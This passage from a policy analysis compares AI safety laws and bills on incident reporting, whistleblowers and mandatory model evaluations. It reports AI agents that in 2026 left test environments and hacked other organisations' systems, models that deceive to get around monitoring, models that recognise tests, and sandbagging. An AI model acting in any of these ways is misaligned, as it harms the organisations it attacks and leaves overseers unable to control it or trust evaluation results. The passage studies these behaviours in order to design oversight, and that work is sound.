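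The bill penalises those developers for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or not responding to its findings, but not for missing the standard. If a verifier finds the safeguards inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill leaves the circumstances "mandating corrective action" to future rules. The verifier risks more, because the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it has verified fail the standard, unless it identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

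Congress could turn the standard into a duty in one sentence: "A very large frontier developer shall not deploy or internally use a frontier model while the most recent verifier's report finds its risk mitigation inadequate." To find a violation, a court would then need only the report and evidence that the developer had deployed or used the model. The drawback is that the verifier, a private company, would have something close to a veto over releases.

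### Rules and principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes specific rules from high-level principles. A rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a named protocol, while a principle might require only that their systems be safe and secure. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. Requirements can also fall between the two, and regulators can choose how specific to make each one.

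The choice between rules and principles also differs from the choice between regulating acts and regulating outcomes. A rule can cover an outcome, as in "Keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below one in 10,000", and a principle can cover conduct, as in "Take reasonable care when testing". The FRONTIER Act contains both a rule, the 72-hour reporting deadline, and a principle, the standard for adequate mitigation.

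Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulation start mostly with principles and become more rule-based over time, provided that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply the principles and that governments urgently build up their own expertise. They assume that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them but lack the right incentives, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They accept that someone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules.

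The lack of settled tests for frontier models still supports using principles. The oversight condition is harder to meet. SB 53 lets developers write most of the substance of their own duties but doesn't provide for outside audits. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to meeting the condition, at least for very large developers. A legislature can set rules for reporting deadlines, record-keeping and access to documents from the start, because these don't depend on better science.

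### Testing the outcome standard with numbers

Suppose a developer estimates that its new model has a 2 percent chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and claims $20 billion of benefits. The expected loss is

0.02 × $100 billion = $2 billion

The claimed benefits are ten times the expected loss, so the model passes. It would keep passing until the chance of the loss reached 20 percent. If ten developers each released such a model and the risks were independent, each model would pass, but the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. The bill sets no dollar value on a life. At $13 million a life, close to the value that American transport regulators have used, a 2 percent chance of 10,000 deaths would count as an expected loss of $2.6 billion, which the claimed $20 billion in benefits would also outweigh.

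A defender of the standard could reply that ten such models would bring $200 billion of benefits against $20 billion of expected losses, and that society accepts similar trade-offs elsewhere. But the bill does not specify whose benefits count, so the total could include the developer's own profits while strangers bear the loss. It also does not specify what the benefits should be measured against. If rival models already provide $19 billion of the same benefits, releasing this one adds only $1 billion. The table applies four possible standards to the example, assuming the developer could also buy a $50 million safeguard that would halve the risk.

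| Standard | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefits exceed the expected loss | $20 billion against $2 billion | Passes |
| Added benefits exceed the expected loss | $1 billion against $2 billion | Fails |
| Developer takes every precaution that costs less than the loss it prevents | The safeguard costs $50 million and prevents $1 billion of expected loss | Fails until the developer buys the safeguard |
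| Chance of catastrophe stays below one in 10,000 | 2 percent is 200 times the limit | Fails |

The FRONTIER Act's wording most naturally fits the top row, and under that reading a developer can decline a cheap safeguard because its model passes without it. The precaution standard, which resembles the test for negligence in American courts, would require that safeguard. It also depends less on estimates that nobody can make well. An evaluator who can't tell a 2 percent risk from a 5 percent risk may still be confident that the safeguard cuts the risk by at least 0.05 percentage points, which is enough to justify spending $50 million to reduce the risk of a $100 billion loss. A fixed limit protects the public most clearly, but nobody can yet measure a one-in-10,000 risk from a frontier model. The EU Code has each signatory set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and proceed only if its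 model meets them, but it lets the signatory choose those criteria.

Estimates matter most under the bill's approach. If the true chance of disaster were ten times the developer's figure, the model in the example would no longer pass. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems would do the cost-benefit analysis themselves. Verifiers partly address this objection for very large developers. But a verifier has to report only once every six months unless circumstances change, and the bill does not require developers to wait for the report before releasing a model. ARI is therefore right that the developer still makes the first decision. The government could still issue an emergency order, and the bill's test for issuing one does not consider benefits.

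### Which incidents a developer must report

Incident reporting gives a regulator information that a developer's plans and forecasts cannot. The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

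California lists almost the same incidents, but it counts weight theft and loss of control only if they cause death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report it to California until someone was hurt. The amended text published by the New York State Senate follows California's definition. These laws therefore exclude most *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, even though these are the incidents that give a regulator time to act.

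The federal list, by contrast, is too broad. An employee who opened a file of model weights without permission would trigger a report. The list does not define "loss of control", which could cover both a model that copies itself to someone else's server and a coding agent that deletes the wrong folder. A better definition might cover a model that acts outside the systems its developer authorised, or continues after an instruction to stop. Congress could require prompt reports of these events and a quarterly log of lesser ones.

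Developers will also want to know what happens to a company that reports its own mistake. In American aviation, NASA runs a confidential system for reporting near misses, and the regulator generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations that people report promptly. Neither SB 53 nor the incident-reporting section of the FRONTIER Act offers anything similar.

### A warning from cybersecurity law

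Congress faced a similar question when it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The act requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress set the deadlines itself but left CISA to decide which companies and incidents the law would cover.

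Under a rule CISA proposed in April 2024, an incident would be reportable if it caused a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability; a serious effect on safety and resilience; a significant disruption of operations; or a significant compromise through a third party. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) explains that any one of these would be enough, even if the affected system was not itself critical. Companies warned that the agency would be overwhelmed by reports of little value. At public meetings in June 2026, CISA repeatedly asked critics to supply objective criteria or replacement wording.

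The statutory deadline for the final rule was October 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025) reported the first postponement, and CISA missed the new date too. It sent a final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* noted that the draft was not public. The review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). More than four and a half years after Congress passed the law, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. In a markup of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan warns that defining "critical safety incident" could face similar delays.

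The FRONTIER Act avoids the worst of this because it puts the definition in the statute. It still depends on the agency to set up the "mechanism" through which developers must report. The Under Secretary has 180 days to do so, and if the Under Secretary is late, developers have nowhere to send a report. Congress could name an existing office, such as CAISI, to receive reports in the meantime.

### When the clock starts

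The reporting deadlines differ by more than their length.

| Law | Who receives the report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
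| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | 2 to 15 days |

The EU Code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act allowed 15 days. New York allows 72 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* treats the gap between this and California's 15 days as one of the main differences between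 the two states. California and the federal bill also give developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports must go to law enforcement or, in California, another appropriate authority.

The date from which a reporting deadline runs can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose an agent leaves its test environment and its actions injure someone, so that the incident would be reportable everywhere. An automated log records the departure on day 1. An engineer reads the log on day 3 and realises what it means. An outside company complains on day 8, and an internal inquiry confirms a loss of control on day 12. If the developer "discovers" the incident when the inquiry ends, California's deadline is day 27. Under the FRONTIER Act, the deadline is day 6 if a court treats the engineer's knowledge as the company's, as courts often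 do when the matter falls within an employee's job. Otherwise, the deadline would probably run from the complaint and fall on day 11.

None of these laws clearly starts the reporting period on day 1. The "reasonable belief" test stops a developer from waiting for certainty, but the period still starts only when the developer learns the facts, so one that never reads its logs can delay it. A drafter can prevent this, and penalise bad monitoring, by also covering what the developer *should have known*: "within 72 hours after the developer learns, or through reasonable monitoring would have learned, facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred."

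A three-day deadline works only if the first report can be short. The FRONTIER Act requires the report to give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, plus anything the Under Secretary adds by rule. The developer may amend the report later but has no duty to explain the cause. The EU Code requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. CISA also told companies that they could file a brief report and supplement it. The later reports are likely to be more useful than the first to a regulator that wants to prevent the next incident.

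Confidentiality affects how candid those reports are. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public-records law. According to Fein and colleagues, CIRCIA shields reports from freedom-of-information requests, and also preserves legal privilege and bars regulators from bringing enforcement actions based on a report's contents. The FRONTIER Act tells the Under Secretary to restrict access to incident reports, but its freedom-of-information exemption for verifiers' reports does not cover incident reports. State attorneys general may also choose to receive copies. Under the bill, only anonymised totals would be published, starting by January 2028.

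California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents but applies its civil penalty only to large ones, which leaves a gap in enforcement. The research lab with almost no revenue would have to report incidents but would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to do so. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million a day would apply to all frontier developers.

### The summer 2026 agent incidents

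In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic left test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. Both companies disclosed this themselves, according to a December 2026 Reuters report. In one case, the public first heard from the victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It published its account in July, five days before the agent's developer did.

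Whether each law would have required a report depends mainly on whether it requires injury.

| Law | In force at the time? | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Not as a loss of control, unless someone was injured |
| RAISE Act | No, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same answer as California once in force |
| FRONTIER Act | No, a bill introduced in July | Probably, as a loss of control |
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes, although the Commission could not yet fine providers in July | Arguable, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
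| CIRCIA | Statute passed, reporting rule not final | No duty yet for private companies |

Under SB 53, an incident could still be reportable without any injury if an agent deceived its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test environment could be reportable too, because the exception covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception. A test of hacking ability might not qualify. Escaping an environment through a containment flaw, with no attempt to hide, would not count as deception.

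The FRONTIER Act's loss-of-control trigger has no exception for tests. If the agents ran on models above the 10²⁶ threshold, both companies would probably have had to report within 72 hours of learning what had happened. A developer could still argue that it never lost control, because it could have stopped the agent at any time. Under the definition suggested earlier, both cases would count as loss of control, because the agents acted on systems their developers had no authority to use.

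European law is more open to dispute. Both companies have signed the Code, and a cyberattack by a provider's own agent fits its five-day reporting category if the breach was serious. But some lawyers contend that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The European Commission is preparing formal investigations.

Hugging Face could have used California's reporting channel, which is open to members of the public. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. The FRONTIER Act makes the same distinction. A report from an organisation that a model has attacked is likely to be among the most informative a regulator receives, and a legislature could require the regulator to review such reports too.

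### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about an incident that their company has not reported, or has classified as trivial. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report certain concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

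Like the reporting duty, these protections depend on the Act's definitions. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer on another team who sees the log may not. A covered employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations, including those the Act doesn't cover.

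A safety researcher might learn that an agent has broken into another company's computers and that managers have decided not to report it. Nobody was hurt, so the managers have not broken any reporting rule in California. To be protected as a whistleblower, the researcher would have to argue that the break-in points to a danger of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, or that the company violated its own framework. Either argument might succeed, but the researcher would have to judge this before risking their job. The Act's whistleblower chapter defines theft of model weights more broadly than the rest of the Act, to include theft that causes property damage, but it does not broaden the definition of loss of control in the same way.

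Under the FRONTIER Act, the managers' silence would probably be a clear violation, but the bill would not protect the researcher from retaliation for reporting it. ARI criticises this omission. Employees could use the confidential channel for members of the public, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from dismissing them if it found out. New York's final law also leaves out whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, while Illinois includes it. Congress could build on the June discussion draft, in which DLA Piper lists a ban on retaliation as Section 113. That ban would be most useful if it protected anyone who reasonably believed that a reportable incident had occurred, including contractors and staff outside the safety team, even if they were wrong about the definition.

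## Specifying a mandatory evaluation

A mandatory evaluation should find a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard before something goes wrong, whereas regulators learn from an incident report only afterwards. The law must specify what triggers the evaluation, which version of the model the evaluator receives, what access the evaluator has, and how much time and effort the testing must involve. It must also define a worrying result, and state who sees the findings and what action must follow.

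### What triggers a test

OpenAI and Hassabis both tie the test to a model's release, which is too late for dangers that arise during development. OpenAI concedes that such tests "may not provide governments with sufficient visibility" into how capabilities develop. It would add periodic assessments of the developer's security, internal use of models and progress towards self-improving AI.

The FRONTIER Act relies on regular reports by licensed verifiers on very large developers and has no pre-release test. A verifier must also report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds because of new information or capabilities. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

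Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission decides when to evaluate a model. It can do so if the provider's documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk.

A law also needs a rule for when an updated model must be tested again. Anthropic would require a new system card, a public document on a model's capabilities and risks, for any model that is materially more capable in a listed risk category than anything the developer has deployed before, or that has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The same wording would work as a trigger for a new test, and the second condition would cover a developer that loosens a filter without changing the model.

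The comparison should be with the last version that an evaluator tested. If five successive updates each raise a model's success rate on a dangerous task by four percentage points, a developer could call every one of them immaterial, although together they add 20 points. A drafter could write:

"A developer shall submit a covered model for evaluation before first using it outside the team that trains it, before first making it available to others, and before any change that leaves it with materially greater capability in a covered risk category, or materially weaker safeguards, than the last evaluated version."

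This clause needs an exception for the test itself, since giving a model to an outside evaluator makes it available to others. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" already has one.

### Which version the evaluator tests

Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that screen inputs and outputs. A test of the finished product therefore measures the model and its safeguards together. To measure the model alone, evaluators need a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and the ability to switch off the filters.

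The two tests answer different questions, and an evaluator needs both to interpret either.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails the dangerous task | Model fails | Low concern, if the evaluator tried hard enough |
| Model succeeds | Safeguards block it | Safety depends on the safeguards and on keeping the weights secure |
| Model succeeds | Model still succeeds | The product is dangerous as it stands |

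An evaluator who has only the safeguarded version can't tell the first row from the second. The difference matters if someone later bypasses the filters or steals the weights. It matters even more for an open-weight release, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing, so the evaluator should attempt the same retraining.

Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, asked the EU to guarantee access to both versions. Uuk was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), has no such guarantee, but it lets the Commission ask for any access the provider's own employees have, which would probably include versions without safeguards.

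Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model can change so much in the weeks before release that the test results no longer apply to it. A law could require the developer to certify that the released version matches the tested one, or to list the differences, and to let the evaluator repeat part of the test.

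### What access the evaluator gets

The EU has the most explicit access rule. The AI Act mentions access through an API (the interface that lets outside software query a model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the implementing regulation spells out what those means can include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
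- the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the provider's employees have

The Commission's decision must set out the access it wants and the deadline for providing it, and can set minimum connection speeds. The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track the test, as far as integrity and confidentiality require. Uuk supported this rule because a provider that watched the test could adjust the model's behaviour in response. However, logs also help to detect an intruder who has taken over an evaluator's account, so the Commission would need to keep its own secure logs.

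The list gives possible forms of access, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. A provider could therefore argue in court that the Commission asked for weights when an API would have been enough.

Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators could typically query a model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning, but could not examine its internal workings. They propose three levels of access and match them to the EU Code of Practice's vague requirement for "appropriate" access.

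| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query the model, with and without safeguards, and read its reasoning | Main features of the training data, the standing instructions given to the model, and details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| 2 | Also retrain the model on chosen data and see the probability of each possible next word | Also the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
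| 3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal computations | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues consider level 1 access the minimum under the Code and believe that developers could offer level 2 now. No outside evaluator appears to have had level 3 access to a closed commercial model, though Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, and developers may have given more access than they disclosed. The evidence that level 3 access uncovers hidden behaviour therefore comes from open models.

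Deeper access also creates risks. An evaluator can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and a helpful-only version could assist a cyberattack if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting how long accounts last, or having evaluators work on site.

The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers a broad right to records, staff, systems and any other information they reasonably need, but doesn't mention model weights, retraining or versions without safeguards. Developers may impose security rules that are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A verifier must describe any material limit on its access in its report, which at least helps readers judge how far to rely on the findings. Congress could avoid most disputes over the meaning of "systems"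 by borrowing the list in Article 2.

### How long and how hard the evaluator tries

The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model in 2025. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. It rarely allows time to design a new test, fix one that breaks and run it again.

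Hassabis suggests review "up to 30 days before release". Fortune (2026) reported this as at least 30 days, a minimum rather than a maximum. Under Hassabis's wording, a developer could comply by handing over its model the day before release. Even the full 30 days would be tight, because 20 business days of testing would take up 28 of them, leaving the developer two days to read the findings and fix any problems. A statute should set a minimum period for testing and a separate minimum period for the developer's response.

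The EU regulation does not specify how long the test should last. Uuk had asked for the length to reflect a model's complexity and risk, and for a power to extend it, but the Commission left this to individual decisions.

Results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full capability. An evaluator can rewrite the instructions, give the model software tools, retrain it or let it try again. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 10 attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. In 50 attempts it is about 92 percent. An evaluator could truthfully report 5, 40 or 92 percent for the same model.

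A law that names particular techniques would soon be out of date. It could instead define the opponent and require a record of the work:

"The evaluator shall apply at least the effort that a skilled, well-funded misuser could apply within six months of release, and shall report the tools, retraining, number of attempts and staff hours it used."

### What a clean result proves

A single confirmed success proves that a model can do something dangerous, but a run without any successes or safeguard failures proves much less. Evaluators can use statistics to quantify how much such a run proves.

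Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time someone attacks it. The chance that it survives *n* independent attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

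By the statistical *rule of three*, an evaluator who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

For short questions that a computer can mark, 30,000 trials are manageable. If each trial is an hour-long task for an agent, an evaluator with one week would have to run about 180 copies of the model around the clock, so the EU's power to set minimum speeds for access matters. Human marking at ten minutes a trial would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

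A model with this result could still cause harm. If users send it a million relevant requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 failures a day.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. If an evaluator makes 30,000 prompts by rewording 100 basic attacks, and the rewordings of each attack succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is 100 and the bound is 3 percent. Attackers also don't pick prompts at random. They search for one that works and then share it, so a low average failure rate offers little protection once such a prompt has been found.

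Some outcome standards would limit the yearly chance of a catastrophe. To calculate that chance from a failure rate per attempt, a developer has to estimate how many people will try, how much the model's help adds, and what else would stop them. Testing the model provides only part of the information needed.

### Worn-out tests and models that recognise them

Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer rank them or show that a new one is more dangerous. If one model scores 97 out of 100 and another 99, the 95 percent ranges for their true success rates are about 91 to 99 percent and 95 to 100 percent, so the two models might be equally capable. In July 2026, Nguyen and colleagues listed saturation and the habit of reporting results without their uncertainty among the reasons why frontier assessment is not yet a settled science.

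Hassabis would replace saturated benchmarks and have the standards body build tests that developers haven't seen, so that they can't train models to pass them. A statute can allow for this by requiring "the tests that the agency currently lists". The agency would then need a way to compare old and new tests, because a model that passed in March could fail in June without having changed.

Khan points out that loss of control and self-improving AI, two of the four areas OpenAI wants covered, have no accepted measurement. A law could still require developers to submit evidence on these risks, but setting a pass mark would be premature.

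Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo Research, which evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5, was concerned that the model's low rate of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being evaluated. A related problem is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms. METR, another nonprofit evaluator, wrote that the set-up of its 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", and that it had limited access to information important for interpreting the results. Uuk cites these statements to argue that evaluators should have access to a model's internals.

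If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, even 30,000 trials without a failure measure only how it behaves in tests. Retraining the model or inspecting its internal computations may reveal an ability it is holding back, though neither method is proven on closed frontier models. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic and compare the results with records of actual use. A drafter should require each report to describe any signs that the model recognised the test and how those signs affect the conclusions.

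### What result counts as a concern

The company proposals give little detail on what counts as failing an evaluation. Hassabis wants models to "pass" but gives no pass mark, and OpenAI would have CAISI recommend safeguards but doesn't define an unsatisfactory result. Anthropic comes closest by asking whether the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" with the safeguards active, but it doesn't define "significant".

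For risks that evaluators can measure, the agency could publish a limit before testing starts, so that nobody can change it after seeing the score. The rule also has to allow for uncertainty. Suppose a safeguard's failure rate must be below 0.1 percent and an evaluator runs 3,000 trials. The table gives 95 percent lower and upper bounds on the true failure rate.

| Failures in 3,000 trials | Lower bound | Upper bound | Result |
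|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Just under 0.1% | Meets the limit |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.26% | Inconclusive |
| 10 | 0.18% | 0.57% | Exceeds the limit |

Three failures in 3,000 trials is a rate of 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could be well above or below that. The developer can release this model if the law requires the regulator to prove danger, but must improve the safeguard or pay for more trials if the law requires the developer to prove safety. Bengio and colleagues wanted the burden of proof on the developer, which is the better default for a catastrophic risk. But a law that treats every inconclusive result as a failure could stop nearly all releases while the tests are this immature. Requiring more testing within a fixed period is a reasonable compromise.

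### Who sees the findings

Some evaluation findings should be public, but others would help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues propose sorting results into three tiers from the start: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They warn that officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set the boundaries in advance.

The FRONTIER Act requires each verifier's report to go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes before the government sees it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If a federal or state official challenges a redaction as too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days.

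Anthropic would have the evaluator publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer's main claims and any complaint about how the developer treated it. OpenAI leaves publication to the developer, but a developer can choose which findings to stress, so the evaluator's own review is better evidence. The EU regulation doesn't require anyone to publish evaluation results, although Uuk had asked for summaries.

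### Whether a bad result stops the release

The proposals differ most over what follows a bad result.

| Proposal | Is there a test before release? | What can follow a bad result? | What if the evaluator runs out of time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | Recommendations and public disclosure | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic | Not for every model, but regular outside evaluation | Options include fines, a ban on further releases and limits on existing models | The agency can treat too little time as a violation |
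| Hassabis | Yes, voluntary at first | At the mandatory stage, no access to the US market | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | No, but continuous assessment | Recommended corrections and, for an imminent catastrophic risk, referral within 72 hours for an emergency order | No release depends on the assessment |

Khan writes that under OpenAI's plan "mandatory" quietly becomes closer to "advisory". CAISI would in effect be a well-funded government team that attacks models and requires companies to disclose what it finds. Khan accepts that this could work for most risks, since publicity and liability put pressure on the developer, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Zvi was more favourable in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, writing that the document exceeded expectations but that the details of implementation "matter a lot".

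Khan also recognises the case for an advisory body, which prevents a single government office from deciding what companies may publish. Unreliable tests strengthen that case. A body that wrongly flags one in ten safe models causes some embarrassment if it can only advise, but if it can block releases, it keeps those models off the market until someone corrects the error.

Anthropic's framework offers ways to limit an agency's blocking power. In one version, the agency would have to show a listed violation, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant risk, rather than act on its own view of a model's risk. In another, it would have to sue. It could take temporary measures against imminent dangers, but these would lapse if a court did not uphold them. Both versions are weaker than a mandatory check before each release. The evaluator reviews the developer's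 latest six-monthly risk report, so a developer could release a model before any outsider had examined it.

Fortune considered Hassabis's voluntary first stage politically shrewd, because the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected a licensing regime. The stage would end once the assessment proves "effective and robust", but Hassabis doesn't say who would judge this or by when, so it could last indefinitely. A statute could set a date for the assessment to become mandatory and require the agency to publish reasons for any delay.

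The government can already intervene without a written testing procedure, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. Two days after Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

A drafter could divide the consequences by severity. Most findings would lead to advice and disclosure. A confirmed result above a published limit for a catastrophic risk would delay the release for a fixed period, during which the developer could fix the problem or challenge the finding in court.

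### If the evaluator misses the deadline

OpenAI would let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware. This *missed-deadline default* prevents an agency from blocking a model by never finishing the evaluation, and gives it a reason to hurry.

Khan objects that the requirement then binds least when the agency is most overloaded. The June discussion draft implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the shortage to be of experts and classified computing facilities. Khan suggests either matching funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

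American law has examples of each approach. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually 30 days. The government can extend the wait by demanding more information, but once the wait ends, the companies may merge unless a court stops them. A new drug, by contrast, can't go on sale until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, even if the agency misses its target date.

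An extension works well for a temporary rush. If an agency can complete two evaluations a month and receives five models in one month, three of them are released untested under OpenAI's rule. A one-month extension delays those three developers, but it lets the agency test two of their models in the second month if no more arrive, so only one is released untested.

An extension does little about a permanent shortage of testing capacity. If three models arrive every month and the agency can test only two, the backlog grows until, from the fourth month, one model a month reaches the end of its extension untested. That is the same rate as without an extension, and by then every developer waits longer. Only more capacity, or fewer models that need a full test, would solve the shortage.

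Delay also deprives the public of some of a model's benefits. If a model would bring $20 billion of benefits, spread evenly over two years before it becomes obsolete, a 28-day delay would lose about $770 million of them. If the model has a 2 percent chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and the evaluation would halve that risk, the delay prevents $1 billion of expected loss, slightly more than the benefits lost. If the chance is only 0.2 percent, the delay prevents $100 million of expected loss and is not worth it. An automatic extension therefore makes most sense for models that have already shown a worrying capability in an initial test.

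The start of the period needs as much care as its length. If it begins when the developer submits a form, a developer can use up the time by providing access slowly. The following clause avoids that:

"The evaluation period is 20 business days and begins when the developer has provided all required access. If an initial test has identified a covered capability and the agency has not finished, the period extends once by 20 business days. When the period ends, the developer may release the model unless the agency has found that the model exceeds a published limit or a court has ordered a further delay. If the evaluation is unfinished at release, the agency shall complete it and state publicly that it was late."

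OpenAI's blueprint doesn't require CAISI to finish a late evaluation, so if CAISI misses the deadline, the government might never test the model.

### Certifying the process

Nguyen and colleagues propose certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on a single test. Models, tools and safeguards change after a test, so a certificate based on that score can become outdated. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach with its licensed verifiers. King supports it because Congress doesn't have to write technical standards into a statute.

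The approach also has a statistical advantage. A model that receives a million relevant requests a day reaches 30,000 in about 43 minutes, and evaluators don't have to invent any of them. But a monitor counts only the failures it detects. If it catches one failure in ten, it needs 300,000 requests with no alarm to support the same bound of 1 in 10,000.

The main objection to certifying a developer's process is that a company can follow an approved process and still release a dangerous model. Processes are easier to document than to judge, so certification can become a check on paperwork. An evaluator can reduce this risk by testing the process itself, for example by giving the developer's safety team a model with a hidden dangerous ability and seeing whether the team finds it.

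Monitoring also detects a failure only after it happens. That may be acceptable for harms that start small, and monitoring can reveal problems that no laboratory test would find. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes a paper by Ho and two colleagues as finding that "pre-deployment testing alone cannot identify all AI risks". Ho wants lawmakers to combine checks before release with reports of harm afterwards.

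Once people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't monitor how they use it or withdraw it. The test before release is therefore the last chance for the developer or a regulator to prevent harm, so a drafter has good reason to require a longer test and strengthen the power to delay release.

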